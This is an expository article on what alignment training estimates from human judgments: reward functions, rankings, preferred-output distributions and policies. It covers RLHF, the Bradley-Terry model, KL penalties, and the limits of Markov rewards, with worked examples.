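# What alignment training tries to recover: a reward function, a ranking, a distribution of preferred outputs, or a policy

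## The four candidate targets and the training steps that use them

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act in line with human intentions, preferences and norms. Developers build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by first training them to predict text, using an enormous collection of human writing. A model that does this well can continue almost any document, including false, rude and dangerous ones, and this training favors likely continuations whether or not they are helpful. Developers therefore train the model further, and much of this training relies on people who read the model's answers and indicate which ones they prefer.

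Written rules alone would not be enough for alignment training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people are far better at recognizing acceptable behavior than at describing it formally. To train a model on people's judgments, someone has to decide what mathematical object the judgments are evidence about, and then estimate it. That object is the target, and the candidates are a reward function, a ranking, a distribution of preferred outputs, and a policy. They are easy to confuse, partly because the usual training method involves more than one of them.

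### What each target contains

A prompt is the text a model receives, which may be one question or the conversation so far. A response is what the model writes back. For example, the prompt "suggest a name for my cat" could get the response Miso, Luna or Rex.

A reward function gives each response a number, and better responses get higher numbers. For example, it might give the cat names Miso, Luna and Rex scores of 2, 1 and −3. When a system acts in several steps, the reward function can score each step. Developers can't observe this function directly, so they train a network, called the reward model, to estimate it from human judgments. A ranking keeps only the order of Miso, Luna and Rex, without showing how much better one is than the next. A preferred-output distribution specifies how often each response should appear. If a million people ask for a cat's name, it would be odd to give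 them all Miso, and someone might reasonably want Miso and Luna 45% of the time each and Rex 10%.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each response or action for each prompt or situation. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and shifts toward those that earn more reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a thermostat whose policy is to switch the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. A language model is also a policy, usually a random one, so the same prompt can produce the name Luna one time and Miso the next.

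These targets differ largely in whether they contain ordinal or cardinal information. Ordinal information ranks the options, and cardinal information also measures how much better one is than another. Suppose two diners both prefer soup to salad and salad to fish. One would happily eat all three, and the other has a dangerous fish allergy. If they can have either the salad or a coin toss between soup and fish, the first diner may well take the toss, but the allergic one will not, even though their rankings are identical. The size of the gaps between options matters whenever a choice weighs a chance of something better against a risk of something worse, or one person's gain against another's loss. A model that serves millions of people faces such choices constantly, but the people who train it usually know only how the options rank.

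### How RLHF turns comparisons into a model

The standard way to train on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its modern form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of the system's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called it a tie, or said they could not compare them. Each judgment usually took three to five seconds. A network estimated a reward function from these choices while a policy was trained to score well on it. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

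Five years later OpenAI applied the same idea to its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model served as the reference policy, which is the model before preference training that the final model should stay close to. Next the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers broke every ranking into pairs, so four responses gave six comparisons and nine gave 36. Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

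The next step is to fit a reward model to the pairs, and this needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two responses, and r is the reward function. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(r(x, y₁)) shows that only the difference between the two rewards matters. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. Miso, one point above Luna, should win 73% of their comparisons, and a two-point lead would raise that to 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices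 people made as probable as possible under the formula.

This step turns ordinal judgments into cardinal scores, because the formula converts how often people choose a response into how much better it is. A response that wins three comparisons in four gets a lead of about 1.1 points (the natural logarithm of 3). If everyone slightly prefers soup to salad, and the data contain only that pair, the fitted gap grows without limit. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people make some mistakes however large the true gap is.

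The zero point is arbitrary too. Adding five points to every response's score doesn't change any predicted choice, so researchers have to pick a zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write that the model also assumes that preferences depend only on reward differences and that they are transitive, so that someone who prefers Miso to Luna and Luna to Rex will tend to prefer Miso to Rex. They add that real preferences violate both assumptions.

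In psychology, the same formula is known as the Luce choice rule. Each option has a positive weight in place of exp(r), with the weights scaled to sum to one, and the chance of choosing one option over another is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights. *LESS is More* (2020) explains that the version with rewards follows from assuming that an option's desirability is an exponential function of its reward. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, treat the weights as a probability distribution, which they call the person's implicit preference distribution. If one option is twice as probable as another under this distribution, the person picks it twice as often when comparing the two. The distribution describes how a person picks between two things, which is different from a preferred-output distribution.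 For example, a person who picks Miso over Luna two times in three has not asked for any particular mix of cat names.

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy. Reward alone would be a poor guide. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that a policy that simply maximizes average reward ends up putting all its probability on the single best-scoring response, or on several if they tie for first place. It does so even when the reward model is perfect. And reward models are not perfect: they are reliable only for text that resembles the text they were trained on. So the quantity that training maximizes has two parts:

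average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average runs over prompts and over the responses that the policy π writes to them. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in this case how far π has moved from the reference policy π_ref. It is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), so it is zero when the two agree and large when π favors responses that the reference policy almost never gives. Taking it in the other direction, with the average over the reference policy's responses, generally gives a different number. The constant β sets the price of moving. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, and a small one lets it chase reward. (Notation varies: Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse, so a large β in their survey means a weak penalty.)

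The best possible policy under this objective has a known form. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to": compute the right-hand side for every response, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Say the reference policy answers Luna 90% of the time, Miso 10% and never Rex, and Miso's reward is one point higher than Luna's. With β at 1, the ideal policy answers Miso only 23% of the time, because the reward has not overcome the old habit. At β = 0.25 Miso's share is 86%, and at β = 0.1 it is above 99.9%. The human judgments are the same in all three cases. How often the finished model says Miso depends on the judgments, on what the model did before, and on a constant that an engineer chose.

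This procedure worked well from the start. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Recipes have since grown. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that uses about a million preference pairs and then adds reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, does most of its reinforcement learning on such problems and uses preference-based reward models near the end. By 2026 some developers train several specialist models and merge their skills into one. Human preferences are now one of several sources of reward, but developers who use them still follow roughly the steps above.

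Some methods skip the reward model. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides the field into methods that learn a policy directly from preferences and methods that first estimate a utility function, and notes that learning directly can need much more data. Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

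### When a policy and a distribution are the same thing

For a given prompt, a policy and a preferred-output distribution each assign a probability to every response. They are therefore the same kind of mathematical object, and counting them as separate targets may seem unnecessary.

A language model writes a response token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each point it has a probability for every possible next token. *AgentRL* (2025) sets out how the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model starts with "Try" half the time, follows it with "Miso" 80% of the time and then stops 90% of the time, it gives the response "Try Miso" with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36%. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes the situation at each token as the prompt plus the tokens so far. Nothing from outside is added between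 tokens, so the token probabilities determine the distribution over complete responses.

Probabilities in a target policy mean something different from probabilities in a preferred-output distribution. A target policy is behavior for the model to reproduce. Suppose a hospital trains a model to answer patients the way its best nurse does, and she recommends a phone call over a visit 30% of the time. A faithful imitation will also do so 30% of the time, whether or not anybody ever decided that 30% was right. Someone who instead writes 30% into a preferred-output distribution is saying that this is the share they want.

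How often people do something can be a bad guide to how often they want a model to do it. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. They argue that a model should know about it, but that nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers. In other cases, a particular frequency is the goal. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) consider a developer who wants half of a model's texts to mention women. They point out that a reward computed on one text at a time cannot define this goal, because whether it is met depends on the whole collection, and a text that mentions a woman is no better than one that doesn't.

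The two objects also differ mathematically when a task takes many steps. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary preference training as a single-step problem in which the model receives a prompt and gives one response, and the episode ends. Training usually treats even a long conversation this way, with everything said so far included in the prompt. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as searching the web, editing files or buying things, in an environment that it sees only in part and that changes as it acts. The probability of a whole sequence of events is then the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and of the world's responses to them.

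An agent that buys train tickets might have the policy of booking the direct train, or the slower one if the direct train is full. On a route where the direct train sells out on 40% of days, the agent gets a direct ticket 60% of the time. In a holiday week, when the direct train sells out on 80% of days, that falls to 20%. The distribution of outcomes changes a lot even though the policy stays the same. If a traveler wants direct tickets 90% of the time on this route, no policy can produce that distribution.

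The same gap can hide differences in how agents behave. A second agent might also book the direct train first but, when it is full, buy a first-class seat on another line at triple the price without asking. On a route where the direct train never sells out, the two agents make identical purchases, so specifying the desired distribution of purchases there, however precisely, doesn't determine which agent is wanted. A complete log of every step wouldn't distinguish them either, because neither agent ever encounters a full train. A policy covers situations that have not yet happened, whereas a distribution of results covers only what happens in a particular environment.

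### One hundred people and three responses

A small example lets us compare all four targets on the same judgments. Suppose 100 people judge three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt. Of these, 51 rank A first, B second and C third. The other 49 rank B first, C second and A third. Each person would give the same order if asked again. If they vote on two responses at a time, the results are as follows.

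| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | A wins, 51 to 49 |
| A against C | A wins, 51 to 49 |
| B against C | B wins, 100 to 0 |

Halpern and colleagues observe that standard RLHF treats disagreement between people as noise around a shared judgment. This population contains two groups of almost equal size who want different things, and none of their disagreement is noise. The votes are also purely ordinal, so the table would look the same whether A mildly bores or appalls the 49 people who put it last.

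The four targets will give different answers even though the 100 people's judgments are the same in every case. A reward function requires a number for each response, and a ranking requires a single order for all 100 people. For a distribution, the developer must decide how often each response should appear, including whether C, which nobody prefers to B, should appear at all. For a policy, the developer must fix what the model will do when it receives the prompt, and under a KL penalty that depends partly on what the model was already doing.

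## Reward functions: what they assume and what they can express

The 100 people who judged A, B and C only ranked them, but a reward function also specifies how much better one response is than another. Economists measure such differences by asking people to choose between gambles.

### From gambles to numbers

The two diners both prefer soup to salad and salad to fish. Suppose we offer each of them a choice between a guaranteed salad and a lottery that gives soup with probability p and fish otherwise, and adjust p until they don't mind which they get. The diner without an allergy might reach that point at p = 0.6. If fish scores 0 and soup scores 1, her salad scores 0.6. The allergic diner might not reach it until p = 0.9999, so his salad scores 0.9999, and the gap between fish and salad takes up almost his whole scale.

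In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that such numbers can describe all of a person's choices under risk if the person's preferences satisfy four axioms. Bowling, Martin and colleagues explain these axioms in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). Let X, Y and Z be lotteries, and let X ≽ Y mean that X is at least as good as Y.

Completeness means that for any X and Y, X ≽ Y, Y ≽ X, or both. The person can be indifferent between an apple and a banana, but can't lack a view. Some philosophers think people do lack a view when they compare virtues such as justice and mercy. Transitivity means that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z, so preferences never run in a circle.

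Independence is more demanding. It requires that X ≽ Y hold exactly when pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z, for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues imagine one coin that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and an equally weighted coin that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. It seems obvious that anyone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, whatever weighting the coins share. But a parent with one concert ticket and two children violates independence if she would be equally happy for either child to go, yet would rather toss a coin than simply pick one. She cares about how the outcome comes about as well as what it is.

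Continuity means that if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, some probability p makes the lottery pX + (1−p)Z as good as Y. This rules out infinitely bad outcomes. Suppose the allergic diner prefers soup to salad but would take salad over any lottery between soup and fish, however small the chance of fish. Then no score below 1 fits salad, and a score of 1 would make it as good as soup. People who cross a road to buy milk accept a tiny risk of death, so even death is usually not infinitely bad.

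A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u for which the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

The function is fixed only up to scale and shift. If u works, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. This is because the scores for soup and fish were free choices. Someone could instead score fish 32 and soup 212. The salad must then score 0.6 × 212 + 0.4 × 32 = 140, because it is as good as the lottery. On either scale, the gap between salad and fish is 1.5 times the gap between soup and salad. But a single score carries no information by itself, so Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat rewards as a notation whose meaning lies in the preferences that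 the whole function represents.

RLHF uses reward-model scores as if they were utilities, but it never has people choose between gambles, which would show how much more they value one response than another. The gaps between scores instead come from how often people choose each response, which can be very different from how much the choice matters to them. Suppose 99 people in 100 prefer a medical answer without typos to the same answer with typos, but only 80 in 100 prefer a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, because the error is hard to spot. The Bradley-Terry model then scores the typo-free answer 4.6 points above the one with typos, and the correct diagnosis only 1.4 points above the wrong one, though few patients would agree that the typos matter more.

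Researchers could learn much more about the 100 people from their choices between gambles than from their votes. Suppose they used those choices to score the responses, with each person's favorite at 1 and least favorite at 0. A's average would be 0.51. B's would be 0.49 plus 0.51 times the average score it gets from the 51 people who rank it second. B would come out ahead unless that average was below about 0.04, which would mean those 51 people considered B almost as bad as C. A wins the vote either way. But the researchers would be choosing to give everyone the same range from 0 to 1. The theorem doesn't fix each person's scale, so choices between gambles can't establish that the difference between best and worst matters equally to two people.

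### From one number to a number for each step

In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. If he is right, a reward function can serve as the target for any task.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives a weak version of this. An agent that acts in several steps produces a history, and people can have preferences over lotteries of histories. If those preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be the change in utility that the step brings. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history. Bowling and colleagues point out that the reward for a step can then depend on everything that came before it, which is a drawback.

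Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward function, which depends only on the current step: the state the agent is in, the action it takes and sometimes the state it reaches. Bowling and colleagues found the extra condition that makes this possible. They call it temporal γ-indifference. Write t·X for lottery X with one extra step t added at the beginning. For each step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that

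u(t·X) − u(t·Y) = γ(t) × [u(X) − u(Y)]

for all X and Y. They state the condition purely in terms of gambles, so that it assumes no utilities in advance. With γ(t) equal to 1, it works like this. A coin toss decides whether you get a wonderful vacation or a dull one, and one of the two will begin with a night in an airport. You must not mind which. Someone who thinks the airport would spoil the wonderful vacation but make no difference to the dull one fails the condition.

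Their theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every step t and history h, where the empty history has utility 0. Applied repeatedly, this gives the first step's reward, plus the second's multiplied by one discount, plus the third's multiplied by two, and so on. The reward is now fixed up to scale alone, because adding a constant to every step would change how histories of different lengths compare. Most training uses one fixed discount for all steps, and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the fifth axiom to that case.

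Applied to values, the condition means that past events can make the choice between two continuations matter less, or not at all, but can never reverse which one is better. Many ordinary values violate this condition. For example, paying a friend $50 is better than keeping the money if you borrowed it last week, but hardly required if you have already paid it back.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

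Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, approached the hypothesis from the designer's side. They imagine that Alice has a task in mind and must choose a reward function for Bob, who will learn to maximize it. Defining a task only by its best policy would leave out distinctions Alice might care about, such as whether a robot that misses its goal stands still or walks into a fire. Abel and colleagues therefore define a task in three broader ways, all of which assume a known environment with a finite number of states and actions.

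A task can be a set of acceptable policies, each of which assigns one action to each state. A reward function expresses this task if every acceptable policy has the highest possible value and all the others have lower values. A policy's value is its expected discounted total reward from the starting state. In a looser version, acceptable policies can have different values as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. A task can also be a partial order on policies, which a reward function expresses if the policies' values follow that order. Or it can be a partial order on trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length, and then the trajectories' discounted total rewards must follow the order.

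Abel and colleagues proved that for each of these definitions there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward function works. Their clearest example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one state. Suppose a care robot looks after a patient who needs one pill a day, in the morning or the evening. Two pills a day are dangerous, and without a pill the patient goes untreated. The robot's state is only the time of day, which alternates whatever the robot does.

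Let m₁ be the total discounted reward from giving a pill every morning and m₀ the total from not giving one. Let e₁ and e₀ be the corresponding totals for evenings.

| Policy | Value | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Morning pill only | m₁ + e₀ | Yes |
| Evening pill only | m₀ + e₁ | Yes |
| Both pills | m₁ + e₁ | No |
| No pills | m₀ + e₀ | No |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to m₁ + m₀ + e₁ + e₀, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both beat the unacceptable ones. If the acceptable policies tie for the highest value, M, the values of the unacceptable ones must also add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both equal M, and all four policies are optimal. Intuitively, if a morning pill and an evening pill each add reward, taking both yields more reward than taking one. The same addition over a single day rules out the corresponding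 orderings of policies and trajectories.

The pill task also fails the fifth axiom. An evening pill is better than none if no pill was taken that morning but worse if one was, and no value of γ can reverse a preference in this way.

Abel and colleagues' looser definition is useful even for a milder task, such as giving the patient no more than one pill a day. If a reward function makes no pills, a morning pill and an evening pill tie for the best value, two pills must tie as well. But a penalty of one point per pill satisfies the looser definition, because the three acceptable policies get 0 or a small loss and the unacceptable one gets a larger loss.

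Their other main example concerns a state that the agent never reaches. No reward function can favor one policy over another if they differ only in that state. For example, any reward function gives the two ticket-buying agents equal values on a route where the direct train never sells out. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases from the start because they define goals by what happens, and the same things happen under both policies. That is reasonable for judging results in one environment, but less reassuring for a developer who will later use the agent on a route where trains do sell out.

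### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient method to check whether a reward exists and construct one if it does. For a set of acceptable policies, the method works as follows.

1. For each acceptable policy, compute how often it visits each state on average, counting later visits at a discount. Do the same for its neighbors, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
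2. Treat the rewards as unknowns. A policy's value is its visits multiplied by the rewards and added up, so every condition on values is a linear equation or inequality.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have equal values, and require each neighbor's value to be lower by at least a margin ε.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear conditions, to make ε as large as possible.

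If the largest possible ε is above zero, the rewards express the task; otherwise, no Markov reward does. For the pill task, it is zero. The method runs in reasonable time even with many states, provided rewards can take any value. If they must come from a short fixed list, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

Abel and colleagues estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by generating tasks at random, each a set of acceptable policies. Their standard environment had four states and three actions, which allows 81 policies, and the effects of actions were random but fixed. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount, the randomness of the environment, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed. They tested 200 tasks for each setting.

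In nearly every setting, some tasks couldn't be expressed by any reward function, though more could be under the looser definition. The clearest trend was that tasks became harder to express as the acceptable policies became less alike. This fits the pill example, where the two acceptable policies disagree in both states. The experiment shows that failures also occur outside specially built puzzles, but not how often they affect real goals, since people rarely want a random set of policies. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may depend on the environments they used.

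They also tested a reward that their method had constructed. In a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways, they wanted an agent to be extremely cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs, agents trained on the constructed reward quickly learned an acceptable policy. Agents trained on the reward most people would have written down, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, ended up with a slightly wrong policy.

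### Which human goals fall outside

Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if a task is a single policy with one definite action per state, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal, such as one that rewards the agent for following it. They nevertheless require the reward to order all policies correctly. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward has to distinguish between the imperfect policies that training might produce.

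Several familiar kinds of goal fail this standard, including those that combine objectives in any way other than a weighted sum. For example, suppose one reward measures how well an assistant serves doctors and another measures how well it serves patients. In general, no single Markov reward can express the aim of doing as well as possible for whichever group is worse off. This limit is related to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that under certain conditions a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

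Risk aversion is also hard to express with a Markov reward. Someone might prefer a sure 5 points to a 50% chance of 11, even though the gamble averages 5.5. For a single choice, a utility function that values each extra point less than the last can capture this preference. Over many steps, whether a gamble is worthwhile can depend on how much the agent has already earned, and the current state may not record that. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable trajectories identically can differ only in scale and shift. A Markov reward therefore can't reproduce the standard formulas for risk aversion in every environment. A designer who knows the environment well can sometimes build a reward that works there, but it may fail elsewhere.

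They also consider the instruction "always be able to return to the starting point." This instruction concerns what the agent could do, which depends on the environment. If the environment is known, a designer can list the states from which return is impossible and penalize them. In general, no single reward function does this in every environment. Abel and colleagues likewise found tasks that a reward function can express in each of several environments separately, but that no single reward function can express in all of them. This is a difficulty for a training target meant to carry a person's values into new situations.

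### Rewards with memory

The pill task becomes easy if the robot remembers whether it has already given today's pill. The evening then splits into two states, and the robot can earn a point for giving a pill in the state where it hasn't yet given one and for withholding it in the other. Bowling and colleagues observe that adding information to the state in this way also lets a reward function express some forms of risk aversion.

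Rewarding an agent based on its full history is difficult because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. An agent that makes 20 yes-or-no choices has more than a million, and learning a separate value for each is impractical. Reward machines are a compromise that keeps only part of the history. A reward machine is a small set of memory states with rules for moving between them, and the reward depends on the memory state as well as the current step. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), for example, an agent in a simulated office earns 1, 2 and 10 points for completing three jobs in the right order. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that the machine keeps just enough memory to make the reward Markov again, so ordinary training methods still work.

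Ordinary reward machines have a fixed number of memory states, so they can't keep an unlimited count, such as whether a library user has returned as many books as she borrowed. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) replaces them with a richer monitor that can count. With either approach, someone still has to know which facts about the past matter, which is simple for pills but much harder for promises, grudges and favors.

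Chatbot training mostly avoids this problem because the reward model receives the whole conversation and the complete response, so it can reward a reply that contains exactly one warning. The problem returns when developers score an agent's steps separately, or when the record they score leaves out something that matters. If they score whole histories, a person must judge hours of an agent's work at once instead of one step at a time.

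### Rewards with several numbers

Another fix keeps the robot forgetful but gives it more than one reward. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) sets a minimum for each reward's discounted total and accepts any policy that meets them all. In his version of the two-state example, each pill would earn +1 on one reward and −1 on the other, with minimums of 2 and −8, so the discounted number of pills must be between 2 and 8. With a discount of 0.9, this rules out never giving a pill, which scores 0, and always giving one, which scores 10. Giving pills only in the morning scores about 5.3 and only in the evening about 4.7, so either policy is acceptable.

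Miura proves that this approach can separate any set of acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones, as long as each policy always takes the same action in a given state and no acceptable policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as an unacceptable one. It needs at most one reward per unacceptable policy, so if two of 81 policies are acceptable, the proof guarantees only that 79 rewards are enough. The method only sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable, and gives no reason to prefer one acceptable policy to another.

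The pill task shows a more serious weakness. Suppose the robot tosses a coin each morning and each evening to decide whether to give a pill. Its discounted total is 5 on average, well within the limits, but the patient gets two pills on a quarter of days and none on another quarter. Tighter limits and extra Markov rewards can't make up for the missing memory, because on any Markov reward the coin-tossing policy earns exactly the average of what the two acceptable policies earn, so it meets every minimum that both of them meet.

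Bowling and colleagues show that limits on averages also conflict with independence. Suppose a delivery company wants the fastest plan with an accident risk of at most 1%. It prefers a slow plan with a 0.5% risk to a fast one with a 1.5% risk, because the fast one breaks the limit. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that snow will keep the vans in the depot, where the risk is zero. The overall risks fall to 0.25% and 0.75%, so both plans are allowed and the company switches to the fast one, even though the snow doesn't change what either plan does on a clear day.

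Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, keep independence and give up continuity. They allow an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than none, whatever else is at stake. The reward then has two parts in strict order. The agent first minimizes the chance of the terrible outcome and considers everything else only to break ties. As with ordinary rewards, there is always a best policy that doesn't randomize and doesn't depend on where the agent starts, which limits on averages can't guarantee. But a hospital robot that followed this rule might never leave its charging station if every trip carried a one-in-a-trillion risk to a patient. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that the approach suits only goals that people would never trade off, and that these may be uncommon in practice.

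No repair is best for every purpose. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an agent's objective and finds none that is both broadly expressive and easy to optimize. One of the more powerful ones needs a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which is 48 rewards even for four states and three actions. Markov rewards remain popular largely because they are easy to work with, since an algorithm can calculate the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it, without reconsidering the past.

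### The training penalty and independence

RLHF departs from the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms even when its reward function satisfies them, because it subtracts a KL penalty from the average reward. When the reference policy gives every response the same probability, the penalty is equivalent to a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Suppose two names, Miso and Luna, earn equal rewards. A policy that picks each name half the time scores about 0.69β higher than one that always picks Miso, where β is the weight on the penalty. Under the independence axiom, the two policies should score the same.

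Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, proposes reconciling the two by applying independence only to randomness in the world and using different axioms for the agent's own choices. One is that the ratio of two actions' probabilities should depend only on the difference in their values, whatever other actions are available. With a few further conditions, this leads to the exponential formula for RLHF's ideal policy when the reference policy gives all responses equal probability. Pitis interprets the bonus as the value of being able to choose.

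He acknowledges that the ratio condition fits poorly when some options are near copies of others. If Miso and Luna are equally good names for a cat, each should appear half the time. Adding "Miso!" as a third response with the same reward gives each response a probability of one third, so the cat is called Miso two times in three. Language models can word almost any answer in many ways, and under this condition an answer gains probability simply by having more wordings.

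## How much of a reward function data can determine

Even if a person's values fit a reward function, a developer has to infer it from the person's behavior or choices, and usually many functions fit that evidence equally well. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as the arbitrary zero point of a reward model's scores. But two functions that fit all the evidence can also lead to opposite recommendations later.

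In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) offer a general test for whether ambiguity is harmless. They treat a source of data as a function f, which takes the true reward function R and returns the data that R would produce, such as a person's best policy or her ranking of every possible history. They assume unlimited data, so more data couldn't resolve any ambiguity that remains. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the data can't distinguish R₁ from R₂, and the two belong to the same group. A good learning method will find the right group, but the data don't determine which member the method returns.

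Whatever the developer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy, is also a function, g. The ambiguity is harmless if g gives the same result for every member of a group:

if f(R₁) = f(R₂), then g(R₁) = g(R₂)

For example, a ranking of soup, salad and fish is enough to choose a dish, because every utility function with that ranking has the same favorite. But it isn't enough to decide whether to take the coin toss that divided the two diners. Further calculation can't fix this, because anything a developer computes from the ranking alone leaves the utility function at least as ambiguous as the ranking does.

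### Moving reward earlier or later

Tasks with several steps have a kind of ambiguity called potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Choose any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state s, with 0 for states where the task ends. Then replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and γ the discount. Each step now gains the discounted potential of the state it reaches and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole history these changes cancel, except for the potential of the starting state. Every history from the same start therefore shifts by the same amount, and all policies keep their order.

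Suppose a courier can take a parcel from the depot to a customer either directly or through a station. The discount factor is 0.9, the station's potential is 10, and the other potentials are 0.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to station | 0 | 9 |
| Station to customer | 10 | 0 |
| Depot straight to customer | 8 | 8 |
| Total through the station | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 |

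The original and shaped rewards both make the station route worth 9 and the direct route worth 8. On the station route, the original reward comes entirely from delivering the parcel, while the shaped reward comes entirely from reaching the station. Watching the courier choose between routes can't show which reward is right.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning means estimating a reward function from behavior. Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that they did so partly because they thought a reward function often describes behavior much more compactly than a policy does. Their method looked for a reward function under which the expert's behavior earned clearly more reward than every alternative.

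If the courier always takes the best route, an observer learns that the direct route is worse but not by how much. It could be worth 8 or −1,000. Knowing which route is best is enough to reproduce the best policy in the same environment. However, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that this knowledge is almost never enough to rank all the other policies. That ranking matters because training rarely finds the best policy.

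A courier who sometimes errs reveals more about her reward function than one who always takes the best route. A common model, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(k × A). Here A is the action's advantage, which is its value minus the value of the best action, assuming the person acts perfectly afterward, and k measures how strongly she responds to differences in value. With k at 1, the courier takes the station route 73% of the time, and an observer who knows k can infer that this route is worth one point more than the other. That point is the difference in value between whole routes, not the reward for a single step.

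This evidence can't distinguish reward functions that differ only by potential shaping or in how they divide an action's reward among the states it might lead to. Suppose a train is late half the time. One reward function gives 10 points for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late, and another does the reverse. Taking the train is worth 5 points on average under both, so a traveler would make the same choices with either one, even though the second rewards lateness.

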